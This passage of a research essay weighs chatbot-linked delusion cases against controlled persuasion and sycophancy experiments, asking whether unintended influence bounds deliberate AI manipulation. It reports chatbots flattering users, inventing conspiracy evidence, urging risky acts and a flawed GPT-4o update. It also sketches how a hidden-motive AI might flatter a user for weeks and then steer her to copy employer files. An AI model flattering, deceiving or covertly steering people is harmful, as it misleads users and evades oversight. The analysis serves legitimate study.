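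An experiment could separate the chatbot's effect from the user's vulnerability, but Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to manipulate a chatbot's behaviour to study delusions. Researchers could more easily defend a trial that gives a random half of volunteers an improved chatbot, such as one that stops at midnight or questions grand claims. If those volunteers had fewer or milder symptoms than the rest, the ordinary chatbot must have been contributing to the symptoms.

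When someone stops using a chatbot and starts treatment at the same time, as Ms. A did, it is hard to tell which one led to recovery. Brooks's case is more informative because he gave up his theory within an hour of comparing Gemini's answer with ChatGPT's, too quickly for treatment to explain the change. A belief based mainly on one-sided information should collapse when the person hears the other side, but a psychotic delusion should not. His quick reversal is therefore good evidence that something besides psychosis contributed to his belief, although he was probably already looking for a way out of it when Gemini answered.

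The content of a delusion can also show a chatbot's influence, when a person repeats a detail that the chatbot introduced. That doesn't show that the chatbot made them ill, since people have long had delusions about the technology of their time. But the content of a delusion affects what a person does. Someone who believes that strangers on television are mocking him may stop watching, while someone who suspects his own mother may confront her. Even if Soelberg would have become paranoid anyway, ChatGPT could have affected whom he feared and what he did about it.

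### Influence that works through a vulnerability

The evidence best supports the view that chatbots worsen or hasten trouble in people who are already at risk. There is little evidence that they cause psychosis in people with no vulnerability. The chatbot can still be a cause when the user was vulnerable, because an event can have several necessary causes. Suppose that among 1,000 people who have gone two nights without sleep, one would become delusional without a chatbot and five would with a flattering one, while chatbots have no effect on people who are well rested. Lack of sleep would contribute to all five cases, but four of the five people would not have become delusional without the chatbot.

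Blaming the vulnerability also shifts attention away from the product. In *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility*, Jutla (2026) raises this objection to the UCSF case report, which recommends better "AI literacy" among other measures. Jutla points out that Ms. A's understanding of the technology did not protect her. He compares chatbot companies to the gambling industry, which steered research and policy towards people with gambling problems and away from its own practices. According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma a woman experienced delusions of communicating with her dead brother*, Jutla also thinks the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause of Ms. A's illness. This is consistent with his objection, because a company can be responsible for making a vulnerable person worse.

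A chatbot may also influence users by making a belief they already hold stronger and more absorbing. Mehta and colleagues note that beliefs resembling delusions are fairly common in the general population. The ones that need treatment differ from the rest largely in how firmly people hold them, how much they think about them and how much distress they cause. A chatbot that discusses such a belief for hours every day could plausibly turn a harmless oddity into an illness, even if the user held the belief beforehand.

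Influence that works through a vulnerability is still influence, but it doesn't show that the chatbot could have led the person to believe or do anything at all. Grief and lost sleep made it easier to convince Ms. A that her brother was waiting for her, but she was already moving towards that belief when she opened the chat. They may not have made her easier to convince of something she had no wish to believe. To show that kind of power, a chatbot would have to lead a vulnerable person to a belief or action that came from neither the person nor the illness. Eugene Torres's account comes closest, since he says ChatGPT urged him to take ketamine and leave his family, but nobody has published a medical history that would show what state he was in at the time.

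## Comparing the cases with controlled persuasion experiments

In persuasion experiments, unlike in the crisis cases, researchers decide in advance what the chatbot should get people to believe, so nobody has to work out afterwards who set the direction of the conversation. Researchers also usually assign people at random to the persuasive chatbot or to a comparison, such as a chat about something unrelated, which the crisis cases lack. The average difference in outcome between the two groups, called the treatment effect, estimates the chatbot's influence without anyone having to guess what would have happened otherwise.

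### How far one conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about nine points.

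The models were most persuasive when they used many facts. Telling them to do so moved people 27% further than telling them to "Be as persuasive as you can" (10.6 points against 8.3). Extra training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%. In the most successful method, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind, and the chatbot then sent the reply with the highest prediction out of at least 12 candidates. This resembles the training that makes chatbots flatter people, except that it favors replies that change minds instead of replies that win approval. The method raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, but added only about 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained extensively. Giving the chatbot information about the participant added about 0.4 points.

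The facts were often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use plenty of facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Newer models can be more persuasive than human experts in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that the models moved people's views 4.6 points further. Of the participants who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. But when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage seems to come mostly from the number of claims it can make, since it normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation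 but only about 12 under those limits. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

### Convincing people of something false

Political opinions are a poor match for the beliefs in the crisis cases, because reasonable people can disagree about them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on a closer match, belief in conspiracy theories, with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100 could continue. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory.

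The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed and permission to invent evidence. Among the 1,092 participants, belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The typical conversation took about five minutes. Seven percent of people moved 40 points or more towards the theory, and 16% moved that far away from it. Costello and colleagues raise the possibility that truth has an advantage in producing big changes of mind. Part of the gap could also come from the scale, since participants started at 55 on average and so had more room to fall than to rise, and anyone who started above 60 could not have risen by 40 points.

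Afterwards, the researchers told the people who had heard the case for a conspiracy that the AI might have lied, and a fresh chatbot rebutted the false claims one by one. Their belief dropped by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. In the second experiment, which used ordinary GPT-4o, one participant started out 49% sure that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour. They were 99% sure after talking to the chatbot and 10% sure after the correction.

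OpenAI's normal safeguards made little difference. Ordinary GPT-4o agreed to argue for the conspiracy in 97% of cases and raised belief in it by 11.9 points. Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate arguments worked much better, cutting the rise by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points. In 15% of the conversations with this instruction, the chatbot did not argue for the conspiracy and often argued against it. In the rest, it still had about 64% of the effect it had without the instruction, because true facts can mislead when they are presented selectively.

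The fourth experiment tested newer models, and their effects differed much more. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction to mislead and lowered belief by 14.0 points. The 13.6-point figure is therefore neither a fixed property of chatbots nor an upper limit.

Costello and colleagues compared two persuasive chatbots with each other and did not include a neutral conversation as a control. They justify this with earlier work, including *Just the Facts* (2026), in which people who talked to an AI about something unrelated barely changed their conspiracy beliefs. That makes the averages believable, but it supports the 7% less well, because a few people may give a very different rating the second time by chance.

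### Whether manipulation works better than argument

The Google DeepMind experiments of Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulative methods from their results. Some participants talked to a model instructed to use specific manipulative techniques. Others talked to a model that was given only a goal and told not to deceive. A third group read cards that argued for the same side, so the experiments measure the effect of a conversation compared with one-sided reading.

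A belief counted as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already on the model's side moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. It counted as flipped if someone on the other side crossed the midpoint. Going from 48 to 52 is therefore a flip, but the larger move from 60 to 79 doesn't count as strengthening. A flip also falls well short of creating a belief in someone who had never considered it.

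| Share of participants who changed | Cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Public policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Only the public policy conversations were checked for manipulative techniques. In those, 30.3% of replies contained at least one when the model was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a goal, yet the two versions changed nearly the same share of minds. In the health conversations, the version instructed to manipulate did better, but its instructions also lacked the other version's ban on deception, which may account for some of the difference.

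Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change fewer minds, while those that cast doubt on the people and institutions around the participant tended to change more. The second pattern recalls ChatGPT telling Allan Brooks that he didn't need his brother to believe him. Neither pattern is strong evidence of a technique's effect, because nobody randomised the individual techniques. A model might turn to fear mainly when a participant is already resisting, which would make fear look useless. The software's technique labels also matched those of human raters on only 57% of a set of deliberately difficult examples.

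In the crisis cases, counting manipulative phrases in a chat log is therefore a poor way to measure how much the chatbot influenced the user, because a conversation with few such phrases could still be very persuasive.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) also tested manipulative conversations, with 1,035 people. Their ratings moved by an average of about 16 points, but this counts movement both toward and away from the chatbot's position, so it can't be compared directly with the 13.6 points for conspiracies.

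### From belief to action

People's actions are the most alarming part of the crisis cases, so experiments that measure only opinions leave out a great deal. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults across two experiments to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

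The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on opinions and on signatures was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few points, a correlation had to exceed about 0.5 in the first experiment and 0.7 in the second to be statistically significant, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate link. The correlations also compare versions of the chatbot rather than individuals, so they don't show whether the people who changed their minds were the same people who signed.

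Other results support the idea that opinion and action respond to different things. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points. Leading people through a series of increasingly specific commitments raised it by 20.6 points, and letting the chatbot combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who already did.

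That last finding fits the crisis cases better than any other result here. Stein-Erik Soelberg already suspected his mother when ChatGPT agreed with him, and Brooks already believed in his theory when ChatGPT told him to warn the authorities. A chatbot can affect what people do without changing their minds, if they already lean towards doing it. But signing a petition takes a minute and almost no effort, so people don't have to overcome much reluctance to do it.

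AI can also persuade people to take small actions, such as donating to charity. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. An AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

Belief can also change without much effect on behaviour. In the last experiment by Costello and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 raised belief in a conspiracy by more than 20 points. The share of participants willing to publish a post supporting it rose by less than 9 percentage points, and that rise could be due to chance. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect. Brooks wrote to the US National Security Agency, so either his belief was much stronger than the participants' or something had removed that caution.

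### Weeks instead of minutes

The effects of a single conversation fade, but not completely. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that people kept 36% to 42% of the change a month after talking to GPT-4o about politics. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a short persuasive chat still affected moral judgements two weeks later. In the longest follow-up, 5 to 10 months after the conversation, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

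In a crisis case the effect has no time to fade, because the next conversation starts within hours or the same one continues. Researchers have begun to study repeated conversations, though on a much smaller scale. *Talk2AI* (2026) collected four rounds of persuasive conversations with 770 Italian adults. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) brought people back after two weeks and again after four, for conversations of about nine turns each. Its chatbot corrected false news stories, which is the opposite of what happened in the crisis cases.

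The experiment that came closest to testing long exposure to a chatbot did not involve persuasion. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialising less. No group went without the chatbot, so either change could have come from something else, such as the holidays.

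People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after accounting for where they started on these measures. But they chose how much time to spend, so having a bad month may have led them to use it more, rather than the other way around.

Participants also used the chatbot much less than the people in the crisis cases did. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month, while Brooks's conversation took 300 hours. Even the heaviest user in the trial averaged under 28 minutes a day, or about 13 hours in total, and Brooks could spend most of that time chatting in a single day. The trial can't show what happens at his level of use, and it did not measure whether anyone's beliefs became stranger.

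A more recent experiment avoided the problem of self-chosen use by taking chatbots away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and blocked their access to AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI.

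This is better evidence than the four-week trial provides that ordinary use can make people somewhat lonelier. However, the effect was small, and it was no larger for people who had been spending more time with AI each day. The effect on loneliness also depends on the product. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a semester-long trial, loneliness fell faster among students who had an AI tool designed to improve well-being than among those who did not. The most important point for the crisis cases is that people who turn to a chatbot may talk less to other people, who are often the ones who notice that something is wrong.

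### Where the experiments and the cases differ

| | Persuasion experiments | Crisis cases |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's instructions | Argue for a side chosen by researchers | None known to promote a particular belief |
| Length | Usually 5 to 15 minutes | Often weeks or months |
| Stakes | A rating, a signature, a pound or two | Relationships, work, sometimes lives |
| Choice of topic | Usually the researchers' | Usually the user's, at least at first |
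| Reason to keep talking | Payment, plus some interest | The user wants to |
| Outcome reported | Average change across everyone | The worst that happened |
| Correction | Often a debriefing straight afterwards | Often none, or more agreement from the chatbot |

Some of these differences make chatbots look more persuasive in the experiments than they are in everyday use. A model instructed to persuade will keep arguing for its position, whereas the chatbots in the crisis cases mostly followed the user's lead. Paying participants also keeps them in conversations they would otherwise leave. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues doubt that many people would voluntarily sit through long political arguments with an AI. The users in the crisis cases talked to chatbots without being paid, and several found it hard to stop.

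Length and choice of topic have the opposite effect. A person can dismiss an argument about rail subsidies more easily than one about their own genius or their dead brother. The conspiracy experiments come closest to the cases in topic, because participants picked the theory. But Costello and colleagues excluded anyone who rated it above 75, which ruled out people who were nearly convinced at the start, as Soelberg may have been.

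The method of persuasion differs too. In the experiments on opinions, the most effective approach was to give people a large number of claims. The chat logs from crisis cases are full of praise and agreement, and we may learn little about the effect of praise from experiments that measure the effect of claims. Experiments on flattery that isn't meant to persuade, such as the number-rule task, match that part of the cases more closely, though their stakes are even lower.

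The most important difference may be when and how people were corrected. In the conspiracy experiments, participants were corrected within minutes, after the researchers told them that the AI might have misled them. Brooks's quick recovery suggests that correction can also work after three weeks, but he had sought it out. Someone who has told their family, quit a job or contacted the police over a belief has much more to lose by admitting it was false, and no experiment has tested correction under those conditions.

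### Why neither result converts into the other

The experiment in which a chatbot achieved a 13.6-point rise in five minutes doesn't show what would happen over a month. Starting at 55%, a rise of that size multiplies the odds of a belief by about 1.8. If each of ten conversations in a row did this, the person would end up more than 99% certain. If the first conversation used up all the good arguments, the person would still be at about 69% after ten. Both assumptions fit the result of a single five-minute conversation equally well.

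An average also doesn't show how many people moved. A rise of 13.6 points could mean that everybody moved by that much, or that 27% of people moved 50 points and the rest did not move. Costello and colleagues report enough detail to rule out both extremes, but their 7% is not a rate of crises. The participant who reached 99% certainty about chemtrails had not stopped sleeping or cut off a brother. For a strong belief to lead to a crisis, the person also has to dwell on it, act on it and go uncorrected for long enough to do damage, and experiments measure almost none of this.

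It is no easier to infer a chatbot's average effect from a catastrophe, because mainly the extreme cases become known. One dramatic case could occur whether the chatbot has no effect on almost everyone or changes everyone a little. If a chatbot with a billion users seriously harmed 1 in 100,000 of them, it would harm 10,000 people, but the average change across all users would be far too small to notice.

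For the same reason, the absence of disasters in experiments is weak reassurance. Suppose that none of the 76,977 people in the political experiments came to serious harm. By a standard rule, when an event has not happened in n trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n, which here is about 1 in 26,000. A rate just under that would still mean about 39,000 people harmed among a billion users. This limit would apply only to conversations that last about nine minutes.

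### What an ethical experiment could measure

Researchers can't ethically try to produce a delusion, but there is still plenty of room between a nine-minute chat and a breakdown.

One useful experiment would vary the number of conversations. Researchers could randomly assign healthy volunteers to one, five or twenty chats in which a chatbot argues for a harmless false belief, such as a made-up origin for a place name. A comparison group would chat about something else. This would show whether the effect keeps growing with more conversations or levels off, and how many people change their rating by 40 points without hearing the chatbot's arguments. If the researchers told everyone the truth at the end, they could also see whether the belief is harder to undo after twenty conversations than after one.

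Such a trial would have to exclude people at risk of psychosis, who may be most likely to come to harm. A trial that gives a safer chatbot to a randomly chosen half of the participants would be more suitable for them because, like the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, it removes a possible harm instead of adding one.

Researchers would also need to measure more common outcomes that come before a crisis, such as lost sleep, a sharp rise in certainty about an unusual idea, or hiding the conversations from family. If one of these happened to 2% of people with the usual chatbot and 1% with the safer one, a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For crises that happened to 2 in 100,000 people with the usual chatbot and 1 in 100,000 with the safer one, it would need about 2.4 million in each group to have the same chance.

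## Whether unintended influence sets a lower limit on deliberate manipulation

The crisis cases may show the least that a deliberate manipulator could do, though they can't show how persuasive chatbots are on average. The argument has three premises.

1. The chatbots in the crisis cases had no goal of changing anyone's mind.
2. They changed some people's minds a great deal anyway.
3. A system that had such a goal, and more skill, would do at least as well.

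By this reasoning, Allan Brooks's case sets a lower limit on what deliberate manipulation could do. If a merely agreeable program could help convince Brooks, a recruiter, that he had broken the encryption behind the world's banks, a program that was trying to convince him of something should be able to do at least as much.

People who worry about advanced AI have made the point more cautiously. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an August 2025 online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the cases "a small amount of evidence" about how easily AI might manipulate healthy people. It adds that chatbots don't seem strategic about causing delusions. For example, a chatbot that has influence over a hedge fund manager doesn't get him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it. The supplement mainly uses the cases as evidence that companies can't reliably control how their models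 behave, an argument that holds even if every user was already close to a breakdown. The lower-limit argument depends much more on who the users were and which way they were already heading.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest example of influence that a company didn't want is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew within a week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the release on April 24 and finished it the next day. One of the update's several changes added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new version flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

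OpenAI had tested the update before release, and most of the results looked good. The small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' reactions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI rewrote the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. If Anyone Builds It quotes the old instructions, which told ChatGPT to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new ones, which told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

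The update explains little of what happened in the crisis cases. Adam Raine died two weeks before its release. Brooks first asked about pi a week after OpenAI withdrew it, so he was presumably talking to the earlier version, which OpenAI had restored because it was more balanced. Still, the episode supports the premise that nobody wanted these effects, because once OpenAI saw how the update behaved, it withdrew it even though test users had liked it.

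### What agreement does to people in experiments

If agreement alone can change minds, experiments on ordinary people with a comparison group should show it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either backed them or disapproved. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

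On a 7-point scale, people who had discussed their own conflict with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those who had discussed theirs with the disapproving one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic replies, compared with 75% after disapproving ones. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were about 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions.

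These are big effects for one short conversation, but the experiments had no neutral chatbot. Some or even most of the gap could come from the disapproving chatbot making people more self-critical. Cheng and colleagues say that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. That is a fair reason to doubt that a truly neutral reply exists, but it doesn't show how much of the gap each chatbot caused.

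*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, created by having a second model strip approving language from its replies. The paper reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total. In the longest, 1,364 Americans either went without a chatbot or had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. Brooks's episode lasted about as long but involved far more hours of chat.

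People who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with others. They also became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends or family. In a separate study, people who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort (0.18 standard deviations) to make a friend, partner or relative understand them.

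So flattery seems to make other people look a little worse by comparison. But the sycophantic chatbot left people no more certain of their views than the neutral one did. In another study with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make participants blame the other person more. Cheng and colleagues measured something slightly different, but this finding suggests that criticism accounts for a good part of their result.

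*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also tested political opinions, in three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, as described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with ordinary GPT-4o, a version instructed to affirm their views, or a version instructed to question them. A fourth group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. Across the experiments, affirmation made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreement did the opposite.

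In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated two parts of sycophancy by making some chatbots give facts and others only validate or disagree. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Brooks received both praise for his genius and a stream of supposed applications and results. If the experiment's findings apply to his case, the supposed results did more to convince him than the praise.

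### An ordinary chatbot can pull people back

All these effects came from chatbots that researchers had set up to agree. The lower-limit argument depends on what ordinary chatbots do, and the evidence suggests they have little effect. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) notes that Rathje and colleagues found no effect from standard models. The paper's own experiment is the most serious challenge to the idea that everyday sycophancy influences people much.

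In the study, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included splitting money between savings and shares, giving to a stranger and working out a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or talked for about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. If sycophancy strengthens people's initial leanings, those who leaned in opposite directions should end up further apart.

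The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning, and it flattered users in all 30 tasks. Yet it brought the two sides closer by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between people who decided without a chatbot. The more sycophantic chatbot raised supporting considerations 77% of the time and left the gap about as wide as it was without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would push people apart.

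Their explanation is that the chatbot told people things they hadn't considered, and that this outweighed the flattery. This fits the results, since people who used the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors on questions with a right answer. But more sycophancy cancelled the benefit.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions after talking to an ordinary chatbot, either of two sycophantic ones, or one instructed to put accuracy first. But the study had 200 people across the four chatbots, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

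The crisis cases could still have happened as reported. Someone who spends three minutes with a chatbot on an unfamiliar tax problem can learn a lot from it, even if it flatters them. By the hundredth hour of a conversation about a private theory, a person has probably heard most of the real information the chatbot will offer, but it keeps agreeing with them. No experiment has followed people for that long.

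But the results do affect the premise that chatbots changed some minds greatly. If ordinary chatbots hardly move the average person in the direction they were already leaning, or even pull them back, then the crisis cases come from the far end of a very wide range of effects. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users by February 2026. The most extreme outcomes among that many people show what is possible, not what is likely for a given person. A manipulator that needs to influence one particular official or engineer will probably face someone much closer to the middle of the range. It could do better only if it could choose its targets and tell who was susceptible.

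### What "unintended" leaves out

People mean different things when they say the chatbots had no goal. OpenAI's staff didn't want ChatGPT to make anybody delusional, and as far as anyone can tell, ChatGPT wasn't planning to either. One reader of the online essay *Take precautionary measures against superhuman AI persuasion* saw weak evidence that ChatGPT "seemingly tries" to induce psychosis under some conditions. Another thought this unlikely, because a model that matches the user's mood would produce the same conversations. The second reader's view is more convincing, since a chatbot trying to cause delusions would presumably bring up strange ideas with people who had asked about spreadsheets, and the known cases mostly start with something the user said.

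Training can favour influence without either the company or the model intending it. When OpenAI rewarded GPT-4o for getting more thumbs-ups, it was training the model to produce a reaction in people, even though the reaction it had in mind was satisfaction with a good answer. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the incentive existed without the intent. A chatbot with this much practice at pleasing people already has some skill at influencing them.

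If a chatbot's ordinary training has already made it persuasive, a deliberate manipulator could probably add less to its influence. In the political experiments, choosing each reply for its predicted effect on opinion hardly helped models that companies had already trained extensively. The crisis cases would still set a lower limit, but it might be close to what a deliberate attempt could achieve, whereas people who cite the cases usually assume it is far below.

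Pleasing people and persuading them are different skills. Rathje and colleagues traced enjoyment to validation and attitude change to one-sided facts, so a model that learns from users' ratings will tend to get better at validation, which persuades less. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the accuracy-first chatbot as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but it was more likely than the ordinary one to make people less sure of their opinions. A system that learned from changed beliefs instead of ratings could presumably use methods that training on approval discourages.

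Users may also like sycophancy only up to a point. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 54.6% of the 500 participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot when offered three styles, mostly because it seemed to understand them. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, however, found an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Together, these results suggest that training models on user approval makes them more flattering only until users start to dislike it. In that case, the crisis cases happened at a level of sycophancy that users like, and a manipulator who went beyond that level would lose some of their goodwill.

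### Agreement has no destination of its own

The main difficulty with the argument is that a sycophantic chatbot goes along with what the user already believes or wants, while a manipulator seeks a particular result that the user may not be moving toward.

It helps to write the premise about skill a little more exactly. Pick any belief or action t. A manipulator can use any strategy it likes, and simply agreeing with the user is one of them. So, for any user,

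best possible shift towards t ≥ shift towards t from agreeing

This inequality is hard to dispute if the manipulator is at least as capable as the sycophant and nothing stops it. What it implies depends entirely on how far the sycophant's agreement moves the user towards t. If she already leans towards t, agreement may move her a long way, and the manipulator can move her at least as far. If she leans the other way, agreement moves her further from t, and the inequality gives almost no information about how far the manipulator could move her towards it.

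The average unintended influence across many users can be zero, because a chatbot's agreement can make individual users more certain without changing the average belief, as in Batista and Griffiths's mathematical analysis. Agreement alone therefore doesn't help a manipulator that wants a whole population to accept one specific claim.

An AI system might try to get an engineer to copy files from her employer's servers. If she already suspects the company of covering up a crime, weeks of agreeing with her might be enough, and the crisis cases are a reasonable guide to what could happen. If she likes her job and trusts her boss, a sycophantic chatbot would agree with that too, which would give her no reason to copy the files.

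To move her against her inclinations, the system would have to give reasons she accepts, and people are more selective about those. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, but also an experiment in which few people adopted a chatbot's moral advice when the chatbot justified it badly. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot did move people against their leanings, by about a tenth of a standard deviation on each side, but it seems to have done so by informing them. Informing users is little help to a manipulator whose goal would look worse the more users learned about it, though the conspiracy experiments showed that invented evidence can partly make up for this.

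### Agreeing first and steering later

A manipulator could combine agreeing with pushing by flattering someone for weeks and then steering her once she trusted it. The sycophancy experiments give some support to the first step, gaining trust through flattery. Cheng and colleagues found greater trust and more willingness to return, and participants in the three-week study reported stronger intentions to act on the sycophantic chatbot's advice than on advice from the neutral or challenging ones. They had also come to see the sycophantic chatbot as nearly as good a source of help with a problem as their friends, who might otherwise have talked them out of a bad decision.

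There is less evidence for the second half. Something like it happened to Brooks, who accepted ChatGPT's claim about encryption after days of praise for his theory, but that claim still flattered him and grew out of his own idea. People may react differently when a friendly chatbot starts to disagree. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, so steering users may weaken the trust that flattery earned. A skilled manipulator would try to make every step feel like the user's own idea. None of these experiments had a chatbot agree with people for weeks and then push them toward a belief they weren't already moving toward. Doing this with a harmless false claim would be ethical and very informative.

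### Hidden motives and safeguards

Unlike a sycophant, a deliberate manipulator also has something to hide. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) measured the effect of revealing a chatbot's motive. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, and told all of them that a campaign for the policy was running the chatbot. One group saw no notice, a second saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal.

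| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no real difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot, but showing people the instructions halved the effect. Those participants argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. Leaving early doesn't explain this, since they wrote slightly more messages than the people who saw no notice. In line with the result for the AI label, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies had the same effect on people's judgement of a dispute whether participants thought a person or an AI had written them.

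This only slightly weakens the premise that a system with a goal would do at least as well. A manipulator would be unlikely to publish its instructions, and even the people who read them moved 6.3 points. A system can easily hide a motive in a nine-minute chat, but hiding it for months is harder because the system has to keep steering towards the same end while the user has time to notice a pattern, ask a friend or paste the conversation into another chatbot, as Brooks did. ChatGPT had no plan for Brooks to discover, so it could answer his doubts without risking exposure.

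Safeguards could also make deliberate manipulation less effective than unintended influence. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI explains that the safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on direct harms by malicious users, and sycophancy got through because it wasn't an attack. Such tests are meant to catch requests like an order to manipulate someone, so ChatGPT may refuse that order even though it would encourage a lonely user.

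How much protection this gives depends on the model and on who controls it. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o nearly always argued for false theories on request, while GPT-5.2 mostly wouldn't. Companies also change what they guard against. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that OpenAI dropped "mass manipulation" from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, in a revision on April 15, 2025, just over a week before the sycophantic update. And a company's safeguards don't stop the company itself from using its chatbot to manipulate people, or anyone who runs a model on their own computers and has removed the safeguards.

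### The version that survives

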